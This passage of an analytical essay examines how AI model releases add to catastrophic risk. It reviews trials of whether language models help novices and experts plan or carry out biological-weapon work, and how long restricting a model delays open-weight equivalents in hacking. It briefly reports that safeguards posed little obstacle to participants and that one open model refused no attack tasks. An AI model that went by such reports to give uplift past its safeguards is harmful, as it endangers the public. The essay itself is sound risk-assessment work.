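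Ten releases wouldn't take long, since Moonshot alone published four major models in 2026 and several other companies also publish weights. Each company could truthfully say that its own model made little difference.

Imprecise tests make the problem worse. Some of OpenAI's results had margins of error several percentage points wide. Suppose a test can't reliably detect differences of less than five points, and ten successive models each improve by three. Every comparison with the previous model would be inconclusive, even though the last model would be 30 points above the starting level. Equal gains in test scores may also add very different amounts of harm. A novice might still be unable to complete an attack after nine improvements, and the tenth might supply the missing part.

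Low marginal risk can coexist with extreme total risk even when there are only a few developers. The post *Marginal Risk is BS* argues that with only three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be at least about a tenth of the total. A reply gives the example of three developers that each have an 80 percent chance of building an AI able to kill everyone. The first such AI determines the outcome, and it has a 10 percent chance of being safe. On these assumptions, the chance of disaster is about 89 percent with three developers and 86 percent with two. Each developer's marginal risk is only about 3 points, because the others would probably cause the same disaster. The example disproves the post's one-tenth minimum, but it supports the post's complaint that a small marginal risk can excuse participation in something terrible.

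Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some legal systems would still hold all five operators liable for failing to protect their workers. By analogy, a developer may still be responsible for a risk that several developers create together, even if its own marginal contribution is small.

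### Fixed baselines and absolute limits

One remedy is to compare every release with conditions at the same past date. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from an industry body, says that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, before taking safeguards into account. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) goes further by first estimating each scenario without any language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement. In the example above, a limit of 0.5 points over the original baseline would allow five releases and block the sixth, because it would bring the total increase to 0.54.

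Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as 2023, shows how risk accumulates, but the approach can disadvantage a developer that adopts it alone. If others have already published equivalent models, that developer gives up its release and prevents little harm. The forum also objects that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, which a comparison with 2023 may not account for.

An absolute limit takes those changes into account because it applies to the total risk, whatever its source. Suppose the limit is a 0.5 percent yearly chance of catastrophe. If the background risk is 0.1 percent, four releases that each add 0.09 percentage points would fit within the limit. If cheaper laboratory equipment had already raised the background risk to 0.3 percent, only two would fit.

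Other industries use such limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation standard, under which failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

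Nobody can yet calculate the risk from an AI model precisely, because the catastrophes in question are rare and there is little evidence of how often they would happen. Developers therefore usually set limits on capability, such as OpenAI's "High" level. These limits are easier to test against and don't change when a competitor releases something. But capability is only a proxy for risk, since the harm it can cause also depends on who can use it and what defences exist. Tse and colleagues argue that the limit should be lower for open-weight models, because more people can modify and misuse them and the developer can't intervene.

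Their framework also shows how easily risk assessment can return to a moving baseline. It prescribes the most intensive testing for models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter checks for those well below it. As the frontier rises, a model more dangerous than any from 2025 could therefore qualify for the lighter checks. The framework partly guards against this with fixed "red lines" that suspend release and periodic reviews of cumulative trends, but these protections would have to override the lighter checks whenever the two conflict.

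For each release, developers could report both the increase in risk over what is already available and the increase since a fixed date. The first figure helps a developer judge the effect of its own decision, and the second shows how much risk has accumulated. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least specify which baseline they use, and that they prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. For open-weight models, that preparation has to begin early, because once the published models together exceed a risk limit, withholding the next one only stops the total from rising further, and reducing it requires better defences.

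## How much AI models help someone make a biological weapon

People who want developers to withhold a model usually give biological weapons as their example. One successful attack could cause a catastrophe, because an infectious disease keeps spreading after its release and a severe pandemic can kill millions. The materials are also easier to obtain than those for a nuclear weapon. Few governments produce enriched uranium or plutonium, and they guard them closely, while thousands of laboratories use ordinary biological equipment for medicine and teaching. The main obstacles are therefore knowledge and skill, and an AI model might help with both.

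### Knowledge, planning, skill and deployment

An attacker would face at least four barriers. The first is knowledge of the facts and methods that biologists have worked out. The second is planning, which means turning that knowledge into a workable project by choosing between options and noticing when parts of the plan conflict. The third is laboratory skill, the ability to carry out the plan by hand and recognise when something has gone wrong. The fourth is deployment, which means causing harm with the result before anyone intervenes. Failure at any of these can end the attempt, so an attacker may still fail even with a model that answers questions very well.

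Researchers test each barrier differently. They measure knowledge with exam-style questions, planning with written exercises that experts grade, and laboratory skill with harmless versions of dangerous procedures. Nobody can ethically test deployment, so the evidence on it is limited to expert opinions of written plans.

Laboratory skill is the barrier that sceptics of AI risk rely on most, because much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term covers both easy and difficult skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to spot common failures in weeks to months, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest forms of misuse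 mainly require the basic skills, so inexperience would be a weak protection. Their estimates draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory work at SecureBio. A large trial in 2025 had already tested part of their argument.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners do laboratory work. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the test with 153 participants. They were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had first taken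 a four-hour course on using LLMs.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week. They worked alone on five tasks that together imitated making a dangerous virus, with a harmless one in its place. Participants received goals but no methods, and had to choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample, and the researchers had registered their main outcome in advance.

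That outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed it, compared with five of the 76 without models (6.6 percent).

The trial found no sign that models helped novices finish, but nine completions in total are too few to show that they didn't. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with successes this rare, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard approximation, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6 to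 13.2 percent.

The result is stronger evidence against very large effects. The researchers designed the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of people would finish without models and 40.4 percent with them. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. Four successes in 77 are hard to reconcile with a true rate much above 13 percent. So models from mid-2025 could not reliably take a novice through the whole sequence in eight weeks, but they might have doubled a small chance of success, which would matter for an attack that needs to succeed only once.

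Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, which uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others and allows for differences in ability between participants. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. The upper limits of these intervals also apply only to the average novice using those particular models, and a better model or a more skilled user might exceed them.

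Models more clearly helped people make progress. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The estimated probability that models helped people get further ranged from 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task. The largest difference was in a task that involved keeping human cells alive, which 68.8 percent of people with models completed, compared with 55.3 percent of those without. Those with models also finished it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent. That difference is statistically significant, but when people who dropped out are excluded, random assignment protects less well against other differences between the groups.

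Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Heavier use of the models didn't predict success at the cell task. Of the participants with access, 40 percent never uploaded a picture of their work to a model.

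The trial was easier than a real attempt because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. It was harder because participants couldn't study the tasks outside sessions or ask another person for help, and had to stop after eight weeks. The completion rates therefore don't estimate how many novices could make a weapon, but they do show that a few people with almost no experience can learn quite advanced laboratory work from the internet alone.

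*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an earlier, much smaller pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten novices attempted a routine exercise with harmless bacteria. Those with access to an AI model did somewhat better, but with so few people the difference could easily be luck.

### Bad advice or lack of skill

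Some readers thought the Active Site result confirmed that hands-on skill is a solid barrier. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. To find out which explanation was right, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute, went through the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined a task in which people chose materials and a method on a computer before doing anything by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 percent) finished the task, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several options, including wrong ones, and then used a wrong one. Only 29 had ended up with a plan that could have worked, so the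 success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29).

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 had an unworkable plan, and 17 had a workable plan but still failed. The models often gave wrong advice on a part of the work where text should be most useful. The 41 percent success rate among people with a workable plan may be too high for novices in general, because those people may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, the reanalysis weakens the claim that lack of skill explains the trial's result.

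Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better, which is a reason to expect a different result from a new trial. In November 2026 they still described laboratory trials of more advanced models as future work, so the best laboratory evidence concerns models that are well over a year old.

### Tasks done entirely on a computer

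Models of the same generation helped novices far more on tasks that required no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no biology experience eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who could program, typically worked on one longer coding task each, either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

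Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had an expert score for comparison. The comparison favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no access to models. More strikingly, the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were evidently not getting all they could from the models. Safeguards were little obstacle, since 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

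Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold gain on written questions, while Hong and colleagues found no significant gain in laboratory work. The type of work is a better explanation for the difference than newer technology, because both studies used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and Claude Opus 4, among others. Someone answering a written question can copy a model's answer, and if it is correct, the work is done. In a laboratory, the same person has to notice that a result looks wrong, describe the problem well enough to get useful advice, and carry out that advice by hand.

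Ratios can also exaggerate a gain when the starting point is low. If a novice gets 5 percent of questions right without a model and 20 percent with one, accuracy has risen fourfold, but the novice still gets 80 percent wrong.

Scores for models working alone are even weaker evidence of how much a model would help someone in a laboratory. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology, experts score 22.1 percent on average. Zhang and colleagues note that the best model in an earlier study had already outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on it. If such scores translated directly into help for beginners, Active Site would have found a large effect that same summer, and it did not. A high score on this test is therefore a reason to run a trial with people, but it is weak evidence of what the trial would find.

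### Trials with trained biologists

Most trials with trained biologists test planning. Participants write a plan with a model or with the internet alone, and specialists grade it. In one of the earliest trials, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND reported in 2024 that language models made no significant difference to plans for an attack. Their participants used public versions of the models, which often refused to help. OpenAI and Anthropic have since run trials on model versions with fewer safeguards, and the gains from using a model appear to have grown.

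| Developer and model | Participants | Result compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2024) | 50 biologists with PhDs | Accuracy 0.88 points higher out of 10, not significant |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2024) | 50 students | Accuracy 0.25 points higher out of 10, not significant |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | PhD-level biologists | Score 1.97 times as high |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | PhD-level biologists | Score of 0.64 against 0.37 |

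These figures come from different tasks and scales, so the rows don't form a trend. The Mythos Preview result is statistically significant, and it shows that a model can help people who already know a lot of biology. But even the best plans were not fully workable. A summary of that part of Anthropic's report, *Section 2*, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures for Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

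A score that gives partial credit can mislead in both directions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a plan has ten independent parts and that the scores of 0.64 and 0.37 are the chances of getting each part right. The chance of getting all ten right would be

with the model: 0.64^10 ≈ 1.2 percent

with the internet only: 0.37^10 ≈ 0.005 percent

In this example, a 1.7-fold gain on each part makes a plan about 240 times as likely to succeed completely, yet almost 99 plans in 100 still fail. A modest improvement in average scores can therefore mean a large relative increase in the chance of complete success, even if that chance remains small. The parts of a real plan are not independent, and an expert who finds a fault can repair it, so the true figures could be quite different.

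Expertise also affects how much a person gets from a model. In OpenAI's trial, biologists with PhDs gained more than students in both accuracy and the completeness of their plans, presumably because they asked better questions and recognised more of the wrong answers. Novices have more to learn but are less able to tell when a model is wrong.

### Models from June 2026 onwards

Anthropic sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats its recent models as past the lower threshold as a precaution, though it finds it difficult to say with confidence whether they are.

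In June, the higher threshold became harder to rule out. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 and judged it to be below the threshold but close to it, and thought the model might now be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. The strongest evidence came from a benign task, designing a defence for a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Six teams, each with a PhD-level biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to do it. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that plans like these would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

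Every team in that exercise had the model, so it tested whether specialists kept their advantage, not how much the model helped. It also involved only six teams. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, reports a less dramatic result from a similar exercise. The specialist teams scored slightly higher this time, though graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the generalists'. Together, the two exercises suggest that a model can remove much of a specialist's advantage in writing a plan.

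Exercises closer to the real threat had weaker results. In June, five three-person teams used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic biological attack on paper. They reported moderate to high uplift for most stages and the least for obtaining and producing an agent. Every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic describes no comparison group that had only the internet, so the estimate of uplift depends on the teams' own impressions. In September, biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, indicating that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4, the level of help a world-leading specialist could offer.

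Experts said both models tended to offer optimistic plans and revise them only when someone objected, and that both presented guesses as established figures. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 usually caught its errors, while others carried them into later work. If that holds outside these tests, novices still get much less from a model than its scores suggest.

Later releases have brought small gains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1. In November, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in two research exercises, one in biology and one on rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. In each exercise, at least 13 of the 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found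 "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below the higher threshold but wanted Anthropic to specify what result would have put it above. He expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses and doubts that this kind of testing will detect the change in advance. The LessWrong post *Review of the CB risk determination* also agreed with Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological (CB) risks. But it noted that the judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of these risks for that model.

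These are serious weaknesses, because Anthropic decides which tests to run and how to interpret them. It also has a commercial reason to find its models safe enough to sell, and perhaps another to present them as powerful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, from August, reports that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. That is compatible with the faults above, since a model can excel at a well-defined problem and still manage a long project badly.

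### The gap in testing open-weight models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from closed models. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss was thorough, but nobody used the model in a laboratory or a planning trial. Meta's documentation for Llama 4 mentions an uplift trial with novices but gives no results. DeepSeek had disclosed no biological testing by mid-2026, and Moonshot published no biology results for Kimi K3.

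SecureBio now regularly tests models from ten developers. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) uses 542 expert-written prompts to measure how often models refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. It tests safeguards, so it doesn't measure how much an open-weight model could help once users have removed its refusals.

A model's general ability gives a rough estimate of how much it would help. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly above o3, one of the models in the Active Site trial, so the trial's result is a reasonable first guess for an open-weight model from early 2026. That guess is probably too low for Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3, if they have improved at biology about as much as at other subjects. Nobody outside the developers can be sure they have, because a model's ability in biology depends partly on what its developer left out of the training data.

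### Many novices or a few experts

A small gain for millions of people might be more dangerous than a large gain for a few hundred, or less. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, offer a way to compare them. They treat a biological attack as a chain of N steps, all of which must succeed. People with more "power", meaning skill and resources, have a better chance at each step, and this chance rises along an S-shaped curve. But the number of people falls steeply as power increases. For each level of power,

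expected successes = number of people who try × (chance of passing one step)^N

An attacker's chance of completing all N steps is their chance of completing one step multiplied by itself N times, so small differences in ability become enormous over a long chain. Sandberg and Nelson therefore find that a biological attack is more likely to come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. If the chain gets shorter, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

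The table illustrates this with invented numbers. It assumes that 10,000 novices, 100 trained generalists and ten leading experts try to make a weapon, and that they have a 10, 40 and 80 percent chance, respectively, of passing each step. The totals are far too high for the real world, so only the comparison between groups matters.

| Steps in the chain | Successes by novices | Successes by generalists | Successes by experts |
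|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 6.4 | 5.1 |

The ten experts are by far the greatest danger when there are six steps, but the novices are when there are only three. A model could reduce the number of steps a person has to complete by doing whole steps itself, or by directing a service or machine that does them. That would change the risk more than slightly better advice at every step.

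In the same example, better advice adds the most successes among generalists. If models made novices 1.4 times as likely to pass each of the six steps, novices' expected successes would rise from 0.01 to 0.08. Raising experts' chance of passing each step from 80 to 90 percent would add 2.7 expected successes, while raising generalists' chance from 40 to 70 percent would add 11.4. Help that brings generalists closer to experts has a large effect because generalists are numerous and already competent.

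No trial has shown such a gain across a whole chain of steps. Anthropic's crop exercises suggest that models can bring generalists close to specialists in planning, but the exercises didn't involve laboratory work. If the generalists improved to 70 percent on only three of the six steps, their expected successes would rise from 0.4 to 2.2. Sandberg and Nelson also find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest step limits people most. This fits the Active Site trial, in which models helped novices through the intermediate steps without increasing the number who finished.

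The formula leaves out factors that could change the answer. It assumes each person makes only one attempt, but someone who avoids detection can try again after a failure. It counts all successes equally, although a leading expert might cause far more harm than a novice. It also leaves out how many people in each group want to carry out an attack. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and hardly any of those graduates would ever want to hurt anyone.

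In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that raised concerns about weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company blocked these uses voluntarily, in the absence of legal safeguards. The cases don't establish that any of the scientists intended harm, or that Claude gave them something they couldn't have found elsewhere. But they show that trials that recruit only novices miss part of the problem. Both published laboratory trials recruited only novices, so nobody has directly measured how much a model helps an experienced biologist with laboratory work.

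On present evidence, help for trained generalists is probably a greater concern than help for novices. Models measurably improve generalists' plans, and generalists are better able to catch a model's mistakes and carry out its good advice. That would change if models became good enough to make up for novices' lack of training. In the six-step example, raising novices' chance of success at each step from 10 percent to the generalists' 40 percent would increase their expected successes from 0.01 to 41.

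## How much time a restriction buys

When a developer withholds a dangerous model, other developers can still train an equivalent and publish it, so withholding it only delays access. The delay mostly just postpones attacks unless defenders use the time to prepare. If they spend six months repairing the weaknesses that the model would have exposed, attackers will find less to attack when an equivalent appears.

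### What a delay is worth

The delay ends when anyone makes an equivalent model available without effective safeguards. If the first developer would withhold its model for T₀ months, and N followers would take T₁ to T_N months to publish theirs, the delay is

D = min(T₀, T₁, …, T_N)

An extra follower can shorten the time a restriction buys but never lengthen it. Suppose each follower takes between 4 and 12 months to catch up, independently of the others and with every time in that range equally likely. The restriction then buys an average of 8 months with one follower, 6 with three and 5 with seven, even if the first developer is prepared to wait two years. Withholding the model does slow followers somewhat, because they can't distil it without access.

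The value of the delay also depends on how fast defences improve. Suppose attackers with the model would at first do harm at a rate of one unit a month, and defenders halve the remaining danger every τ months. If defenders start work at once, whether or not the model is public, a delay of D months avoids

harm avoided = (τ ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−D/τ))

The table applies this to a delay of six months.

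| Time defenders need to halve the danger | Total harm without a delay | Harm avoided | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.44 | 1.42 | 0.02 |
| 6 months | 8.66 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| 3 years | 51.94 | 5.67 | 46.27 |

The delay avoids the most harm where defences are slowest, because attackers would have met little resistance during those six months. But 89 percent of the harm there still happens after the delay, compared with less than 2 percent where defences are fastest. These numbers are invented, and they don't include what lawful users lose while they wait. They also apply only if defenders know about the danger and act on it. If defenders start only when somebody publishes an equivalent model, the delay postpones the harm without reducing the total.

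### Adapting to abilities that will spread

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe how people could use the time a restriction provides. They divide the path to harm into steps in which someone develops an ability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Trained refusals, filters and restricted release act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the later steps and takes as given which abilities exist and who has them. Climate policy is similar, since governments can both cut emissions and prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

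Adaptation can help people avoid, defend against or remedy a harmful use of AI. For example, countries can help avoid cyberattacks on power grids by agreeing to trace and prosecute attackers, which discourages attempts. A grid's operator can defend against attacks by using AI to find and fix flaws in its software. Remedies limit the damage from a successful attack. Backup power keeps hospitals running, and a city that has rehearsed restarting its grid can do so sooner.

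Bernardi and colleagues expect restrictions to work less well as the number of developers grows. As costs fall, more organisations, including smaller ones, can develop models at any given level of ability, until a rule that covers them all becomes impractical and intrusive. Some developers will also release models without safeguards, and some countries will let them. Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually so that society has time to adapt. They also recommend using frontier models for defence while widely available models are still less capable.

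Society may waste the time, however. To use it well, somebody has to identify the danger, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. Governments took decades to act against smoking after people understood its harms, and AI models improve much faster than that.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic applied a version of this idea to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its programme, Project Glasswing, helped the selected organisations search important software for flaws before attackers had a comparable model. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

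Anthropic did not have the only such model for long. Within a month, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished, in two of ten attempts, the 32-step network attack later used to test Kimi K3. Mythos Preview had finished it in three of ten, and no earlier model had finished it. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders were losing their head start faster than expected.

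That conclusion went too far. GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so attackers did not gain an unprotected copy. The two models were also less alike than the scores implied. Epoch AI found that some early comparisons used an older version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and that both models scored near the maximum on several tests. The April version was much better than GPT-5.5 at turning flaws into working attacks.

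It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also better at finding flaws. The security expert Bruce Schneier flatly denied it in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security), calling the programme "a fantastic PR move" and complaining that Anthropic withheld the details others would need to check its results. His denial is compatible with Epoch's result, which concerns exploiting flaws rather than finding them. If other models could find many of the same flaws, the restriction protected less than Anthropic suggested, though an attacker still has to turn a flaw into an attack.

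### How long open-weight models took to follow

AISI measures how many months open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking because defenders can use that time to prepare. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model must plan and carry out a long attack, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gave the second result less weight because it had few such networks. It also thought its setup slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it had made no special effort to maximize their performance. In October,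 Epoch AI used a different index and estimated the lag at 6 to 7 months. This is consistent with AISI's range and is not evidence that the gap had widened.

Kimi K3 had looked weak at hacking when it appeared in July. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2 percent on the Chrome browser test, counting partial progress, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. K3 still beat GLM-5.2, which scored 24 percent. UK AISI and CAISI based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on this test alone, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models.

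Distillation may be one reason for K3's weakness. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about subjects such as general knowledge and programming. Claude's safeguards block much offensive hacking, so a model trained on its answers would learn little about it. If K3 was trained this way, safeguards on a closed service also lengthen the time others need to catch up. But this is only a hypothesis, and Moonshot denies distilling K3 from other models.

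Moonshot's next model was much stronger. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from 8 December, reports tests on three new simulated networks with better security than the old ones. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to perform at the level of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had introduced in June. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, gives the scores:

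| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small corporate network | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 attempts |
| Harder version of the same network | 1 success | No success |
| Hardest network | No success | No success |

These samples are too small to show which model is better. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The networks also had no human defenders, so AISI does not infer that either model could break into a well-defended organisation. Still, K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost only about $42. Constantin reported that Moonshot removed hacking data, but the model evidently retained a great deal of hacking ability.

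Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, about five months after Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 and seven months after it announced Mythos Preview. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the April restriction kept that level of ability out of open-weight models for seven months at most. The delay may have been shorter, since GLM-5.3 had come close by September.

By then, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the hardest of the three networks, which neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could do. Defenders with access to the newest closed models therefore still had better tools than attackers who relied on open weights. The lag between open and closed models had stayed about the same, but both had become more dangerous. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models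 in 2027.

### What defenders did with the time

Defenders found flaws much faster than they fixed them. Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws it has reported to the maintainers of open-source software. By May, it had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of fixes for 97, or 6 percent, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629, or 12 percent (Anthropic, 2026).

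Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three repairs a day. The number of reported flaws without a known repair rose from 1,499 to 4,458, which maintainers would need almost four years to clear at the same pace. If they kept repairing the same average share of outstanding flaws each day, half of any group of flaws would be fixed in about 21 months. A seven-month delay would be long enough to fix only about a fifth.

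That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic counts only the repairs it knows about in open-source software, which leaves out what Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products. Sensible maintainers also fix the most dangerous flaws first. The records are unreliable too. VulnCheck, a security company, compared Anthropic's lists after five months and found 70 entries with standard public identifiers in one and 82 in another. It couldn't reconcile the lists with Anthropic's figure of 421 repairs, though it still considered AI very valuable for finding flaws.

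By May, Anthropic had recognized that progress was limited by how quickly people could verify, report and fix flaws. Previously, the limit had been finding them. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some of them asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. More time with Mythos Preview would have lengthened their queue of reports unless someone also helped them write and test fixes.

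Well-staffed organisations did better. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand flaws in October alone and that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. Witts (2026), in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*, reported that by June Britain's government was using frontier models to find flaws that would once have taken "weeks or months" to discover. So the delay was useful to organisations that could act on what they learned.

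A security fix protects people only after they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If open-weight models can do this routinely, the common habit of waiting a few weeks to install updates becomes much riskier. On 1 December, the NCSC advised putting fewer systems on the internet and fixing flaws within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

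The restriction also kept Mythos Preview from most defenders, because the roughly 50 partners with access were a tiny share of the organisations that write or depend on important software. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, which cut off defenders abroad as well as attackers. Limiting access to selected organisations works best when they maintain software that many others use, because one repair can then protect people without access to the model.

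### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the attacks' low cost largely to freely available hacking software, which attackers combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Security teams had built such software to test their own defences.

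The rise is evidence that widely available models can increase real harm, but only weak evidence about Mythos-class abilities. It began before Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten passwords or keys, and the NCSC said the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. AI made the attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper. Withholding the most capable model would not have prevented the rise, because much weaker models can search thousands of organisations for these weaknesses.

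The NCSC did not estimate how many attackers used open-weight models and how many used resold access, so the effect of open weights alone is unknown.

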